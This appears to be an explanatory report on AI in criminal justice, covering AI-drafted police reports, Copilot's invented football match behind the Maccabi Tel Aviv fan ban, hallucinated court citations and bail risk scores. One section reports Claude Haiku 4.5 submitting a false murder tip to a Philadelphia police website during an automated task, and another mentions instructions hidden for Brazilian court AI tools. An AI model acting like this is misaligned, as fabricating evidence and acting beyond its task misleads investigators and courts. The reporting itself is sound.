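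Fenzel did not identify any error in the report. The state police say that troopers must check each draft against body-camera footage and other evidence, and that a supervisor must review it. If the trooper checked the draft, a paperwork problem led the court to release a man who may have been dangerously drunk. If not, the allegations rested on text that nobody had properly checked. The order did not stop prosecutors from continuing the case. Hindustan Times' *US court releases DUI suspect after officer uses AI* reports that the man missed his next hearing on 12 November and still faced the allegations.

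Later that month, Fenzel considered a Draft One report from police in Gilbert, Arizona, about a woman arrested after a family dispute. ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* quotes the order. Fenzel rejected the felony assault charge because the report did not show that the alleged victim had reason to fear immediate injury. He found probable cause for the lesser charges but gave the evidence limited weight because the report did not indicate how much AI had contributed. Gilbert's police replied that they knew of no other commissioner in the county raising such concerns.

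The county's prosecutors had already sent police a model disclosure in which officers would state that they used AI only as a writing aid, for tasks such as grammar and organisation, and supplied all the facts themselves. That might be true of a tool that tidies up an officer's notes, but an officer using Draft One could not honestly sign the disclosure unchanged, because the software selects most of the facts from a transcript. Attaching the transcript or the officer's original notes would answer Fenzel's question more directly than any disclosure statement.

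The rulings also give police a reason not to disclose their use of AI. Both officers disclosed it, which weakened their cases, and an officer who had said nothing would probably have had an easier hearing. Marketplace reports that many departments trying Draft One were not disclosing it. Where no state law requires disclosure, a few more rulings like these could encourage more police to stay silent.

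### Immigration agents and ChatGPT

Some officers use general chatbots that have no link to a recording. In a case about immigration enforcement in Chicago, federal judge Sara Ellis found that an agent had given ChatGPT a short description and some images and asked it to write a report on the use of force. Digital Watch's *AI use by US immigration agents sparks concern* reports that body-camera footage contradicted parts of the agents' written accounts. Ellis said the use of ChatGPT "may explain the inaccuracy of these reports".

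Ellis did not establish that ChatGPT caused the discrepancies, and agents can write false reports without help. But using ChatGPT this way is harder to defend than using Draft One. Whether force was justified depends largely on what the officer perceived at the time, and a model given a brief description and a few pictures has to invent most of that. A court would then be judging the agent's state of mind from sentences the agent did not write. An appeals court later vacated the injunction because the dispute was moot, so Ellis's criticism does not bind other courts.

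Some prosecutors have restricted AI-assisted police narratives without waiting for the courts. King County, Washington, has refused them since September 2024, and Connecticut's prosecutors imposed a moratorium in 2026. Thorne reports in *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* that the head of the national Police.AI centre told forces in England and Wales to pause some uses of generative AI, including preparing court statements. Thorne acknowledges that officers lose some of the time saved if they have to verify every significant claim.

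### What happens to a false line

A false statement in a police report or a medical note can do serious harm, but different people read each document next, and they have different ways of discovering the mistake.

| | Police report | Medical note |
|---|---|---|
| Next readers | Supervisor, prosecutor, judge | Other clinicians, sometimes an insurer |
| Person it may harm | Suspect or victim | Patient |
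| Who can contest it | Usually the defence, after an arrest | The patient, if they read the note |
| Ways to check it | Footage, witnesses | Audio if it survives, a new examination or test, the patient's own account |

Ferguson (2025) explains in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* that prosecutors and judges rely heavily on the police account in misdemeanours and low-level felonies, which receive little further investigation. The report influences the charge, the decision to detain someone before trial, the plea bargain and the sentence. A defendant may plead guilty to get out of jail before anyone has compared the report with the footage.

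A falsely reported threat like the one in the Australian test could therefore keep somebody in custody even though the recording disproves it. A defence lawyer can ask for the footage, but must find the time to watch it. Conversely, if the draft omits a real threat because the victim nodded instead of speaking, a judge may release a dangerous person, and the victim may never see the report.

An error can also damage a sound case. A memo from King County's prosecutors describes an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. An officer who swears that such a report is accurate will be proved wrong on the stand, and defence lawyers can raise the mistake whenever the officer testifies again. In the worst case, prosecutors may stop calling the officer as a witness.

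Unlike police reports, medical notes have no reader whose job is to challenge them, so an error can survive for years as doctors copy it forward. If a scribe leaves out a penicillin allergy, the next doctor may prescribe the drug. But many medical facts can be checked again. A nurse can ask about allergies before giving a dose or take a new blood pressure reading, whereas nobody can observe an arrest a second time. A patient who spots a mistake also has a good chance of getting it corrected.

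Those later checks matter more if the audio has been deleted. Some scribe products delete it soon after producing the note, which protects the patient's privacy but leaves the clinician's memory as the main check on what was said. Police are more likely to keep their footage because it may be evidence.

Footage alone doesn't show how an error got into a report. In July 2025, EFF found that Draft One's original draft disappeared when the officer closed the window, and argued that this made meaningful audits impossible. California has since required police to keep the first draft. Atstupenas told police chiefs that differences between the draft and the final report could matter a great deal if they favour the defendant. If a report describes a threat that never happened, a court without the draft can't tell whether the software or the officer invented it, and an officer who did could blame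 the software.

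## Invented facts in police intelligence and court documents

Some police staff, prosecutors and court clerks have used general assistants such as Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT for research or drafting. They had no recording to check the output against, and invented facts ended up in official documents. When these appeared in court documents, opposing lawyers usually exposed them. A false statement in a police force's intelligence lasted longer because nobody outside the force had the job of challenging it.

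### A football match that never took place

On 6 November 2025, the English football club Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham with no visiting supporters in the ground. West Midlands Police had recommended banning them. The city council's Safety Advisory Group, which advises on safety at sports grounds, had agreed and told Aston Villa not to give them tickets. In a report defending the ban, the police said Maccabi's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but that match never took place.

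Guildford (2026), the force's chief constable at the time, explained in a letter to Parliament how the error spread.

1. On 5 September 2025, the force's intelligence manager used Copilot to find out when Maccabi had last played in the UK. Another officer also ran a Google search. The Copilot result reached the silver commander, who was in charge of tactics for the match, by email the same day.
2. The silver commander included the match in the operational plan.
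3. On 17 September, the intelligence manager mentioned it at the first meeting of the senior officers who set the strategy.
4. The silver commander then put it in a written report, dated 23 October, for the advisory group's meeting the next day.

At any of these steps, somebody could have looked up either club's past results. The chief inspector of constabulary, Cooke (2026), notes in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* that forces usually consult police who have dealt with a visiting club's fans before. West Midlands officers consulted the Dutch police. If they had tried to do the same for the West Ham match, they would have discovered that there was no match.

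The force took longer still to admit where the error came from. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by MPs, describes how Guildford's answers changed. On 1 December, he told the committee that the match came from "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January, he said that the force did not use AI and that a Google search had produced the error. Meanwhile, a member of the force told Cooke's inspectors that the error came from Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination". Guildford wrote that he learned this on 9 January, and he then corrected his evidence.

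The committee concluded that Guildford had not intentionally misled it. But it understood that people within the force had disclosed the use of AI by 6 January, and criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". According to Westminster Brief's *Maccabi Tel Aviv Fan Ban*, a record of the debate on the report, the force was considering AI at the time but had not authorised its use. This may help explain the delay, since staff who use a tool without permission have a reason to keep quiet about it.

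### How much of the error came from AI

The written report containing the invented match could not have persuaded the advisory group to impose the ban, because the group made its decision on 16 October and received the report on 24 October. After public criticism of the ban, the group's chair asked for the evidence in writing and said the group would consider the issue afresh. According to IOPC (2026), a statement by the Independent Office for Police Conduct, the later briefing "underpinned" the ban, but that can only be true of the group's second look at the case.

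Copilot's other errors may have mattered more. The committee saw confidential evidence that some of the main claims about disorder in Amsterdam, where Maccabi had played Ajax in November 2024, also came from a Copilot query. Police repeated some of these claims in a letter to the group's chair on 10 October, six days before the decision. The force had come to oppose admitting the visiting fans because of the events in Amsterdam.

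The table compares four of the report's claims with Cooke's findings.

| Claim in the police report | What Cooke found | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in November 2023 | There was no such match | Copilot |
| The Dutch deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch police said 1,200 | Guildford called it a "professional assumption" |
| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into a river | Members of a pro-Palestinian group apparently threw one Maccabi fan into a canal | Unclear, possibly Copilot |
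| Maccabi fans seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | Official reports mention one assault on one driver | Unclear |

Other failings had nothing to do with AI. The officer who met the Dutch police online threw away his handwritten notes, so Cooke could not establish what they had told him. The force consulted local Jewish representatives only after it had recommended the ban. Some material in the report never went through the force's intelligence unit, which should have validated it.

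Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, had influenced the police assessment. Such bias would make AI errors harder to catch, because an officer who already expects trouble from a club's fans has little reason to question a search result that describes them causing it.

The force would probably have recommended the ban even without the invented match. It had intelligence that some local people were calling on others to "arm themselves", and Cooke found that the silver commander's first briefing to the group was not materially inaccurate. The effect of the false claims about Amsterdam is harder to judge, because the published documents do not show exactly which of them came from Copilot.

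Maccabi's supporters missed the match, and the force's acting chief constable later apologised to members of the Jewish community. The Home Secretary said she had lost confidence in Guildford, who soon announced his retirement, according to The New Arab's *UK*. In August 2026, the IOPC said it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The IOPC has not yet decided whether anyone should face disciplinary proceedings.

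### Two withdrawn federal court orders

In July 2025, two US federal judges withdrew rulings that contained invented material. Both cases were civil, but federal trial judges and their staff also handle criminal cases.

Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued an opinion on 30 June in an investors' lawsuit against the company CorMedix. Defence lawyers reported errors in it on 22 July, and the senator who later looked into the case listed them in a letter to the judge (Grassley, 2025). The opinion attributed statements to the defendants that they said they had never made, included quotations that did not appear in the decisions it cited, and misstated the outcomes of some of those cases.

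Today's General Counsel's *Judge Withdraws Opinion After Fabricated Quotes and Legal Errors Are Exposed* reports that investors suing another company, Outlook Therapeutics, had already cited the opinion to support their own case. An invented quotation in a judge's opinion can affect more disputes than one in a lawyer's brief, because lawyers can cite the opinion as authority in other cases.

Neals (2025) explained in a letter to the federal courts' administrative office that a law-school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission or disclosure, against the rules of both the judge's office and the law school. The court then published an early draft by mistake, before it had gone through the usual checks.

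On 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public education. According to ABA Journal's *After second federal judge withdraws error-riddled ruling, litigants seek explanation*, his order referred to parties and allegations that were not in the lawsuit, declarations that four people had never made, and wording that was not in the law. The state's lawyers pointed out the problems, and Wingate replaced the order on 23 July.

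Wingate at first refused to say what had happened. ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations* quotes his reply to the state's request. He explained in October, after Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to him. Wingate (2025) said that a law clerk had used the AI search assistant Perplexity to help draft the order. Like Neals, he said that the court had posted an unreviewed draft by mistake.

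Both judges changed their procedures. Neals had told staff in person not to use generative AI for research or drafting. He then put the ban in writing and strengthened the review of draft opinions. Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft, and staff must print every cited case from the legal database Westlaw and attach it.

A written ban may help staff who did not know or had forgotten the rule, but it works only if they obey it. Wingate's checks should work even if a clerk uses AI secretly. Printing the cited cases would expose an invented precedent, though it would not have caught the errors the state found in his order. To catch those, the second clerk would have to compare the draft with the lawsuit and the text of the law.

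The errors in Wingate's order may not have changed its outcome. Star-Herald's *State argues Fifth Circuit should remand Mississippi’s anti-DEI law case* (2026) reports that a lawyer for the law's opponents told an appeals court that Wingate had made his decision before the AI draft existed. But more than a year after Wingate corrected the order, the state cited the draft as a reason to give the case to another judge.

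The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use* describes interim guidance from July 2025 that allows federal court staff to experiment with AI and recommends that they consider whether to disclose its use.

### Prosecutors in Nevada County

In August 2025, lawyers for Kyle Kjoller, who was in jail facing firearms charges in Nevada County in northern California, asked an appeals court to rule that his detention was unlawful. The county district attorney's office opposed the request.

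Civil Rights Corps, a non-profit that represented Kjoller, says in *Holding Prosecutors Accountable for Using Erroneous Legal Citations* that the office's response cited nonexistent cases and relied on an irrelevant provision of the state constitution. Government Technology reports that the defence quickly noticed that the mistakes resembled those in another of the office's filings.

The office's explanation changed. Toral's *California Courts Send Clear Message* counts three invented cases and reports that the office first blamed "scrivener's errors", meaning slips in writing or copying. *Kjoller v Superior Court Scholars Amicus Letter* (2025), a brief by legal and technology scholars, records that by November the office had admitted that AI caused false citations in another criminal case but still denied using AI in Kjoller's. In February 2026, the office conceded that the citations bore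 "all the markings" of AI hallucinations. It acknowledged errors of this kind in four felony cases and said that an audit of the previous 18 months had found no wider pattern.

Madison Maxwell, the prosecutor who oversaw three of the four cases, was in her first job after law school, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases* (2026). In a sworn declaration in August 2026, she said that her supervisor had urged prosecutors to use AI but that the office had no policy or training on it. She also said the supervisor had refused to let her immediately report the mistakes to the court and the defence.

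Maxwell was arguing against sanctions, so she had a reason to blame the office, but one detail of her account is still useful for anyone designing checks. She said she had used AI to edit documents and did not know it could add citations to cases that don't exist. A lawyer who asks an assistant to tidy up a finished brief might not think to check the citations again, as they might if they had asked it to find cases.

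Maxwell also said she could not tell which errors came from AI, which from her own drafting and which from symptoms of her diabetes. Drafts saved before the AI edits would have shown which errors the AI added.

The appeals court twice refused to impose sanctions but did order a new bail hearing for Kjoller, according to ABA Journal. He was later convicted of illegally possessing firearms. In January 2026, the California Supreme Court ordered the appeals court to make the prosecutors explain why they should not face sanctions, as the law firm Horvitz & Levy reports. In August, the appeals court decided to appoint a judge to take evidence. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *Nevada County DA faces scrutiny after prosecutors allegedly used generative AI*, the district attorney said the office had taken corrective measures and would work with the appointed judge.

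These events show how an invented case could keep a defendant in jail or contribute to a conviction, though they do not show that either happened to Kjoller. A judge deciding whether to detain somebody may have little time and may trust a prosecutor's account of the law. If the defence does not check the citation, the defendant could spend months in custody because of an invented ruling.

Defence lawyers have made similar mistakes, which may harm their clients. In September 2026, New Mexico's highest court fined Stephen Aarons $5,000 for a brief that his client was relying on to appeal a murder conviction. *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal* (Scarcella, 2026) reports that Aarons had used ChatGPT to summarise the trial, and that the brief contained invented witnesses and police testimony. The court held him in contempt and said it would refer him to a disciplinary board.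 Aarons said he had not understood how far AI could "hallucinate" facts.

### How many court cases involve invented material

The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions in cases where AI produced invented material. It contained 569 cases on 20 November 2025, according to the scholars' brief. By August 2026, Charlotin had counted more than 130 in California alone.

These totals combine civil and criminal cases, and there appears to be no published figure for the criminal share. ABA Journal reported in late 2025 that the database listed only one case as involving prosecutors, from Israel. That would have been less than 0.2% of the total, but this figure excludes criminal cases in which the defence made the mistake. California's public defenders argue that prosecutors' errors are less often discovered, which could also explain the low share.

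A court decision enters the database only if somebody has noticed the false material, so the total depends on how carefully lawyers and judges check as well as how often AI invents things. The total could rise because more people are using AI or because courts are getting better at catching its mistakes.

### Why courts catch false citations sooner

Lawyers reported the errors in Neals's opinion after 22 days and those in Wingate's order within three days. The invented West Ham match was in police documents for seven weeks before the advisory group received it in writing, and the force did not publicly acknowledge Copilot's role until January.

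A legal citation is unusually easy to check because it identifies a specific court decision, which a lawyer can look up in a legal database in minutes. The opposing lawyer can respond to the document and gains an advantage by exposing a mistake. A fabricated case also weakens the rest of the argument, because the judge will wonder what else is wrong.

The West Ham match was just as easy to look up, so the difference was mainly in who had a reason to check. The advisory group depended on the police for its information, and its members were probably reluctant to second-guess them. The Home Affairs Committee concluded that such groups "are not equipped to challenge the evidence they receive" when a safety decision has wider political consequences. The claims about Amsterdam got closer scrutiny after somebody leaked the report and The Sunday Times asked the Dutch police about some of them.

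Most intelligence is harder to check than a football result. It may be a sighting of someone on a particular street or a claim from a confidential source, and no public database can confirm either. The police may have good reasons to keep it secret, but the people it concerns then cannot correct it. If false intelligence leads only to surveillance, its subject may never find out.

A police force could copy part of the court process by asking an officer who did not write a report to argue against it and trace each claim to its source. That officer would need to know where AI had contributed, which staff in Birmingham did not initially disclose to their chiefs. The officer would also need to be independent enough to tell a senior colleague that a claim was wrong.

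Courts can also miss invented facts, partly because checking takes time. Kjoller's lawyers sought $23,000 for the hours they spent uncovering the errors, and a public defender with hundreds of clients cannot spend that long on every case. Judges normally see some applications, such as those for search warrants, before the suspect knows about them, so the defense cannot check them first.

False facts may also be harder to catch than false citations. A lawyer can search for an invented case in minutes, but has to know or read the trial record to notice an invented witness in a murder appeal. All these comparisons are based only on errors that somebody found. Some false citations may have gone unnoticed, and nobody knows how many false statements remain in police intelligence files.

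### The false murder tip in Philadelphia

A member of staff in Birmingham chose to use an AI search and passed on the result, whereas an AI model in Philadelphia sent false information to the police without being asked to contact them.

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police website that collects information about unsolved killings. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the message, in which Claude wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page around the time of the crime. Claude asked the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields blank, according to Reporter.gr's *Μοντέλο της Anthropic εκτροχιάστηκε και υπέβαλε ψευδή πληροφορία για ανεξιχνίαστη δολοφονία*.

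Anthropic was running an automated process in which Claude made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carried them out. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. A test message would do little harm on most websites, but the form on this one was for submitting evidence about a murder.

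A ban on submitting anything destructive arguably covered a false murder tip, but Claude had to recognise the harm to apply it. A ban on submitting forms would have been clearer, though it might not have been enough. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that, in a separate incident, Claude submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. Software that blocks submissions would be a stronger safeguard than an instruction because it would work even if the model did not comply.

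The website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached homicide investigators. Police officials did not explain why the filter caught it. The missing contact details may have contributed, but without knowing the reason, the police cannot assume the filter would stop a more detailed tip. A stricter filter could also block tips from genuine witnesses, some of whom will want to remain anonymous.

If the tip had got through, detectives might have wasted time looking for a witness who did not exist. The tip could have done more damage if they already had a suspect who matched the description, because it would have seemed to place that person near the scene. But it was vague, and investigators would have had no one to interview about it.

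Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude submitted it, and then stopped the process behind it, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. It told the police nine days later, on 7 October, and published a report that Friday. The police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic said the incidents in its report had little real-world impact, but that the same behaviour could do much more harm as models become more capable. It is changing its training and says it now has tools that automatically detect and block such behaviour.

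The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic contacted them. If it had passed the spam filter, investigators could have treated it as a genuine lead for 81 days before learning that an AI had made it up.

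## Algorithmic advice to judges on bail and sentencing

Courts had software that advised judges on their decisions long before court staff began using language models for research and drafting. Many American judges see a risk score before they decide whether to release a defendant or what sentence to impose. In studies, judges often went against the score. In the first randomised trial, in Dane County, Wisconsin, seeing the score changed some of the judges' decisions but did not change what defendants went on to do.

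### How the Public Safety Assessment works

Soon after an arrest, courts in dozens of US jurisdictions use a points system called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) to estimate the risk that a defendant will miss a court date, be arrested again before trial, or be arrested for a violent offence. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) lists the points for the PSA's nine factors, which cover age, the current charge and criminal history, but not race or sex.

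Suppose the police arrest a 21-year-old for shoplifting. The defendant already faces another charge, has one misdemeanour conviction and missed a court date last year.

| Fact | Missed court date | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Missed one court date in the past two years | 2 | 1 | – |
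| Total points | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Result | 4 out of 6 | 5 out of 6 | No violence flag |

At 23, the same defendant would get no points for age, and the new-arrest score would fall from 5 to 4. The pending charge adds three points to that column even though no court has ruled on it. A defence lawyer can check all of this by hand.

Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research explains that each area writes its own policy for turning scores into conditions of release, and that the judge makes the final decision. The score itself does not recommend release or detention, so two counties with different policies can give the same defendant different recommendations.

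### The Dane County trial

In Dane County, court commissioners act as judges at first hearings. They choose between a signature bond, which requires only that the defendant promise to return to court, and cash bail, which requires the defendant to deposit money to be released.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the trial, which assigned cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Court employees calculated a PSA recommendation for every case but gave it to the commissioner only if the case number was even. In both groups, the commissioner also had the arresting officer's sworn account and could hear from the lawyers about the defendant's job, family and criminal history.

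Because every case had a recommendation, the researchers could count how often commissioners agreed with advice they had never seen. The table uses early data on 1,891 cases from Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

| PSA recommendation | Commissioner agreed without seeing it | Commissioner agreed after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 510 of 599 (85%) | 543 of 613 (89%) |
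| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| All cases | 659 of 943 (70%) | 716 of 948 (76%) |

Commissioners agreed with the score's recommendation in 76% of cases when they saw it and about 70% when they did not, a difference of 5.6 percentage points. Even when they saw it, they rejected nearly half of the recommendations for cash bail. The agreement rate alone is therefore not a measure of how far they deferred to the score, and the same caution applies to any assistant whose supplier reports how often professionals accept its advice.

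### Errors nobody can observe

A commissioner can make two kinds of mistake at a bail hearing. One is to release somebody who is then arrested again, which court records will show. The other is to demand cash bail from somebody who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Nobody can observe this second mistake directly, because a defendant in jail has no chance to show that release would have been safe, and one who pays and stays out of trouble might have done so without bail.

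In the group without the PSA, commissioners set cash bail in 238 cases. Based on the records alone, anywhere from none to all of those decisions could have been unnecessary. Researchers cannot assume that these defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records, because the commissioner may have known something the records leave out.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found a way to compare the two groups without knowing how many decisions were unnecessary. Let *R* be the share of all defendants who received a signature bond and were arrested again, and *S* the share who received one and were not. Let *T* be the share who would have avoided arrest if everybody had received a signature bond. The share who faced unnecessary cash bail is then *T* − *S*, so:

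error rate = *R* + (*T* − *S*)

Nobody knows *T*, but random assignment makes it the same in both groups, apart from chance. It therefore cancels out when one error rate is subtracted from the other:

change in error rate = (change in *R*) − (change in *S*)

In Imai and colleagues' early counts, *R* was 22.4% without the PSA and 21.3% with it, while *S* was 52.4% without it and 53.1% with it. The error rate was therefore about 1.7 percentage points lower with the PSA. A simple 95% confidence interval runs from about 9 points lower to 6 points higher, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Ben-Michael's team used a more refined method on slightly updated data and also found no significant improvement, though neither result rules out a modest benefit.

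The PSA never made the decision by itself in the trial, so the researchers could only calculate upper and lower limits for how it would have done alone. These limits still showed that following every recommendation would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the commissioners imposed. Rejecting the advice was therefore often reasonable, unlike at Penda's clinics, where most of the alerts were sound.

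In all these figures, a new arrest counts as a new crime. Many crimes never lead to an arrest, and people who live where the police patrol heavily are more likely to be caught. A score trained on arrests partly predicts police activity, and a trial that counts arrests cannot correct for this.

The same problem affects how developers build scores. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the PSA's designers collected 1.5 million cases but could use only about half, because in the rest the defendant had stayed in jail or the data were incomplete. The formula is therefore based on defendants whom earlier judges chose to release.

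### Why outcomes did not change

Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report the final results. The PSA had its clearest effect on defendants with high scores. Among those with a new-arrest score of 5, 45% received a signature bond when the commissioner could see the score, compared with 58% when the commissioner could not. Yet 28% of all defendants in the PSA group were arrested again, compared with 27% in the other group. The researchers also found no significant difference in violent arrests, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

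They offer two likely explanations. The first is that the PSA did not predict behaviour well in Dane County, where defendants with high scores missed court only modestly more often than those with low scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, cite a review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA. Given one defendant who went on to offend or miss court and one who did not, the tools gave the first a higher score between 64% and 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

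The second explanation is that the type of bail rarely affected behaviour. Griffin and colleagues estimate that it made a difference for only about 5% of defendants, so even a perfect score could have had little effect. If the PSA changed about 6% of decisions and 5% of those defendants responded, it would have altered the behaviour of about three in every 1,000 defendants.

A better algorithm might still improve on judges in other courts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Kleinberg and colleagues in which judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% nearly as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%. In simulations, using a machine-learning model could have cut offending, mostly missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing offending. These estimates assume that judges obey the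 model, and they also depend on assumptions about defendants whom the judges had jailed.

### Where judges were harsher than the score

The PSA tended to be harsher than the commissioners in Dane County, but in a second trial, in four Utah counties, it was much more lenient than the judges. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 cases from the Utah trial. The PSA recommended release without cash bail in about two-thirds of them. Judges released 18% of defendants this way when they did not see the recommendation and 24% when they did. Judges who saw a recommendation for release without cash bail still demanded cash bail about 72% of the time.

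Utah's judges made these decisions online, without a hearing or lawyers' arguments. They had the charges, a paragraph or two from the officer, any criminal history they looked up and, in half the cases, the PSA. The trial suggests that a score can make harsh judges somewhat more lenient. The more weight one gives to the harm of unnecessary bail relative to that of new offences, the better the PSA looks.

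### Kentucky and Virginia

Before these trials, researchers studied states that had introduced scores for everybody at once. Since 2011, Kentucky has required judges to consider a risk score when they set bail. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) used Kentucky as a case study of how judges change a tool's effects. Judges altered their bail decisions sharply at first, but releases rose only a little, and the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. The effect also varied by place. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) quotes a finding that, before the law, courts were about 8 percentage points more likely to detain rural defendants than urban or suburban ones. Rural judges then relaxed their practice more than others did, and white defendants gained more from the change because rural defendants were more often white.

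Judges in Virginia received risk scores to help them choose felony sentences. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that the scores changed who received longer or shorter sentences but led to no detectable gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment. An earlier version of the study reports that judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

Virginia's judges often gave young defendants shorter sentences than their scores suggested. Youth raises a defendant's score because young people reoffend more, but judges can accept that prediction and still choose a shorter sentence if they think a 19-year-old deserves less blame. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges who departed from the scores also tended to give Black defendants longer sentences, which is harder to defend.

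Judges also differ in how well they decide when to override a score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research by Angelova and colleagues on 62 bail judges, some of whom made better decisions than the algorithm. These judges were less likely to release people accused of violence against an adult. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, which hardly predicted misconduct. Telling all judges to follow the score more often would improve the decisions of those who did worse than the algorithm, but might make the better judges' decisions worse.

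### COMPAS and *State v. Loomis*

The best-known dispute about risk scores concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool whose maker keeps the formula secret. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that, among Florida defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants higher-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. The company replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending in both groups. Both claims can be true when the groups reoffend at different rates. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people in one group would reoffend, and 200 of 1,000 in another. A tool labels 500 people high-risk in the first group and 200 in the second, and 60% of those it labels in each group reoffend. It has wrongly labelled 200 of the 500 people in the first group who would not reoffend (40%), but only 80 of the 800 in the second (10%). Making those error rates equal would mean that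 the label no longer meant the same risk in both groups, or that the tool caught a different share of reoffenders in each. In *State v. Loomis*, decided in 2016, Eric Loomis challenged his six-year prison sentence because he could not examine the COMPAS formula. Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It allowed judges to consider COMPAS as long as the score did not determine the sentence and the report containing it included a warning about its limits, including the secret formula.

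### Language models compared with judges

Researchers have begun to test language models on judges' work, mostly with written cases. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions but sympathy did not, while the judges showed the opposite pattern.

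This could count in the model's favour, since legal decisions should not depend on whether a judge likes the defendant. But personal circumstances are often legally relevant in sentencing, and an assistant that ignored them would give bad advice. The experiment used one unusual case and a model that is well out of date, so it is weak evidence of how a current assistant would handle a more ordinary case, such as a burglary.

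*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared sentences proposed by models with those chosen by judges. All the models came closer to the judges' average than the judges themselves did, and the study suggests that well-prompted models can be more accurate than judges. But the test favours typical answers, so a program that gave every burglar the usual sentence could score well even if it missed the facts that made one case exceptional. If all the judges were too harsh towards some group, a model that matched their average would be too.

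Ben-Michael and colleagues asked the open model Llama 3 to recommend cash bail or release from the facts the PSA uses. Following its advice would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the commissioners' decisions did. A newer model might do better, but it would still lack the information the commissioners got from the officer's account and the hearing.

None of these studies measured what happens when a judge reads a model's advice. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) tested written advice on 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States. Some participants saw no AI advice, some had to click for it, some saw it automatically, and some received advice that encouraged them to reflect. The advice could reduce bias, but the effect depended on its design and the type of bias. One was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the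 first number one sees. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite experiments in which judges were prone to it too, so if an assistant proposes 18 months, a judge might choose a sentence closer to that figure even while distrusting the assistant's reasoning.

### Where courts and probation services use assistants

Courts mostly use assistants to prepare material for a decision. In the United States, LearnedHand produces bench memos that link to their sources and flag places where a lawyer may have misstated the facts, according to the Blavatnik School of Government. LearnedHand's chief executive, Shlomo Klapper, argues that judges are overwhelmed and that general assistants hallucinate too much to help them. Klapper is selling an alternative, and overworked judges have the least time to check its memos against the file. Some federal defenders use another product, SentencingStats, to argue for shorter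 sentences by comparing a case with past ones.

In England and Wales, judges have access to Microsoft's Copilot, and the Ministry of Justice has introduced a tool that transcribes and summarises probation officers' meetings with offenders. Brazilian courts use AI tools to process petitions, and two lawyers hid instructions for these tools in one petition.

The clearest public example from a parole board is an older system in Pennsylvania. The board has used machine learning to forecast reoffending, but the system does not summarise the prisoner's file or argue for an outcome. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could find no other machine-learning system in criminal risk assessment.

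An AI assistant's summary of a case may influence a judge more than a proposed sentence would. If a probation service's assistant leaves out that an offender has found a job, the judge may never learn of it. The offender or a defence lawyer could correct the omission at the hearing, but only if they have seen the summary.

### How far the findings apply to assistants

Several findings about risk scores should also hold for AI assistants. Judges weigh blame, punishment and mercy as well as risk, so they will sometimes reject a correct prediction for good reasons. Better advice will do little where the decision has little effect on behaviour. Researchers cannot observe what a detained person would have done if released.

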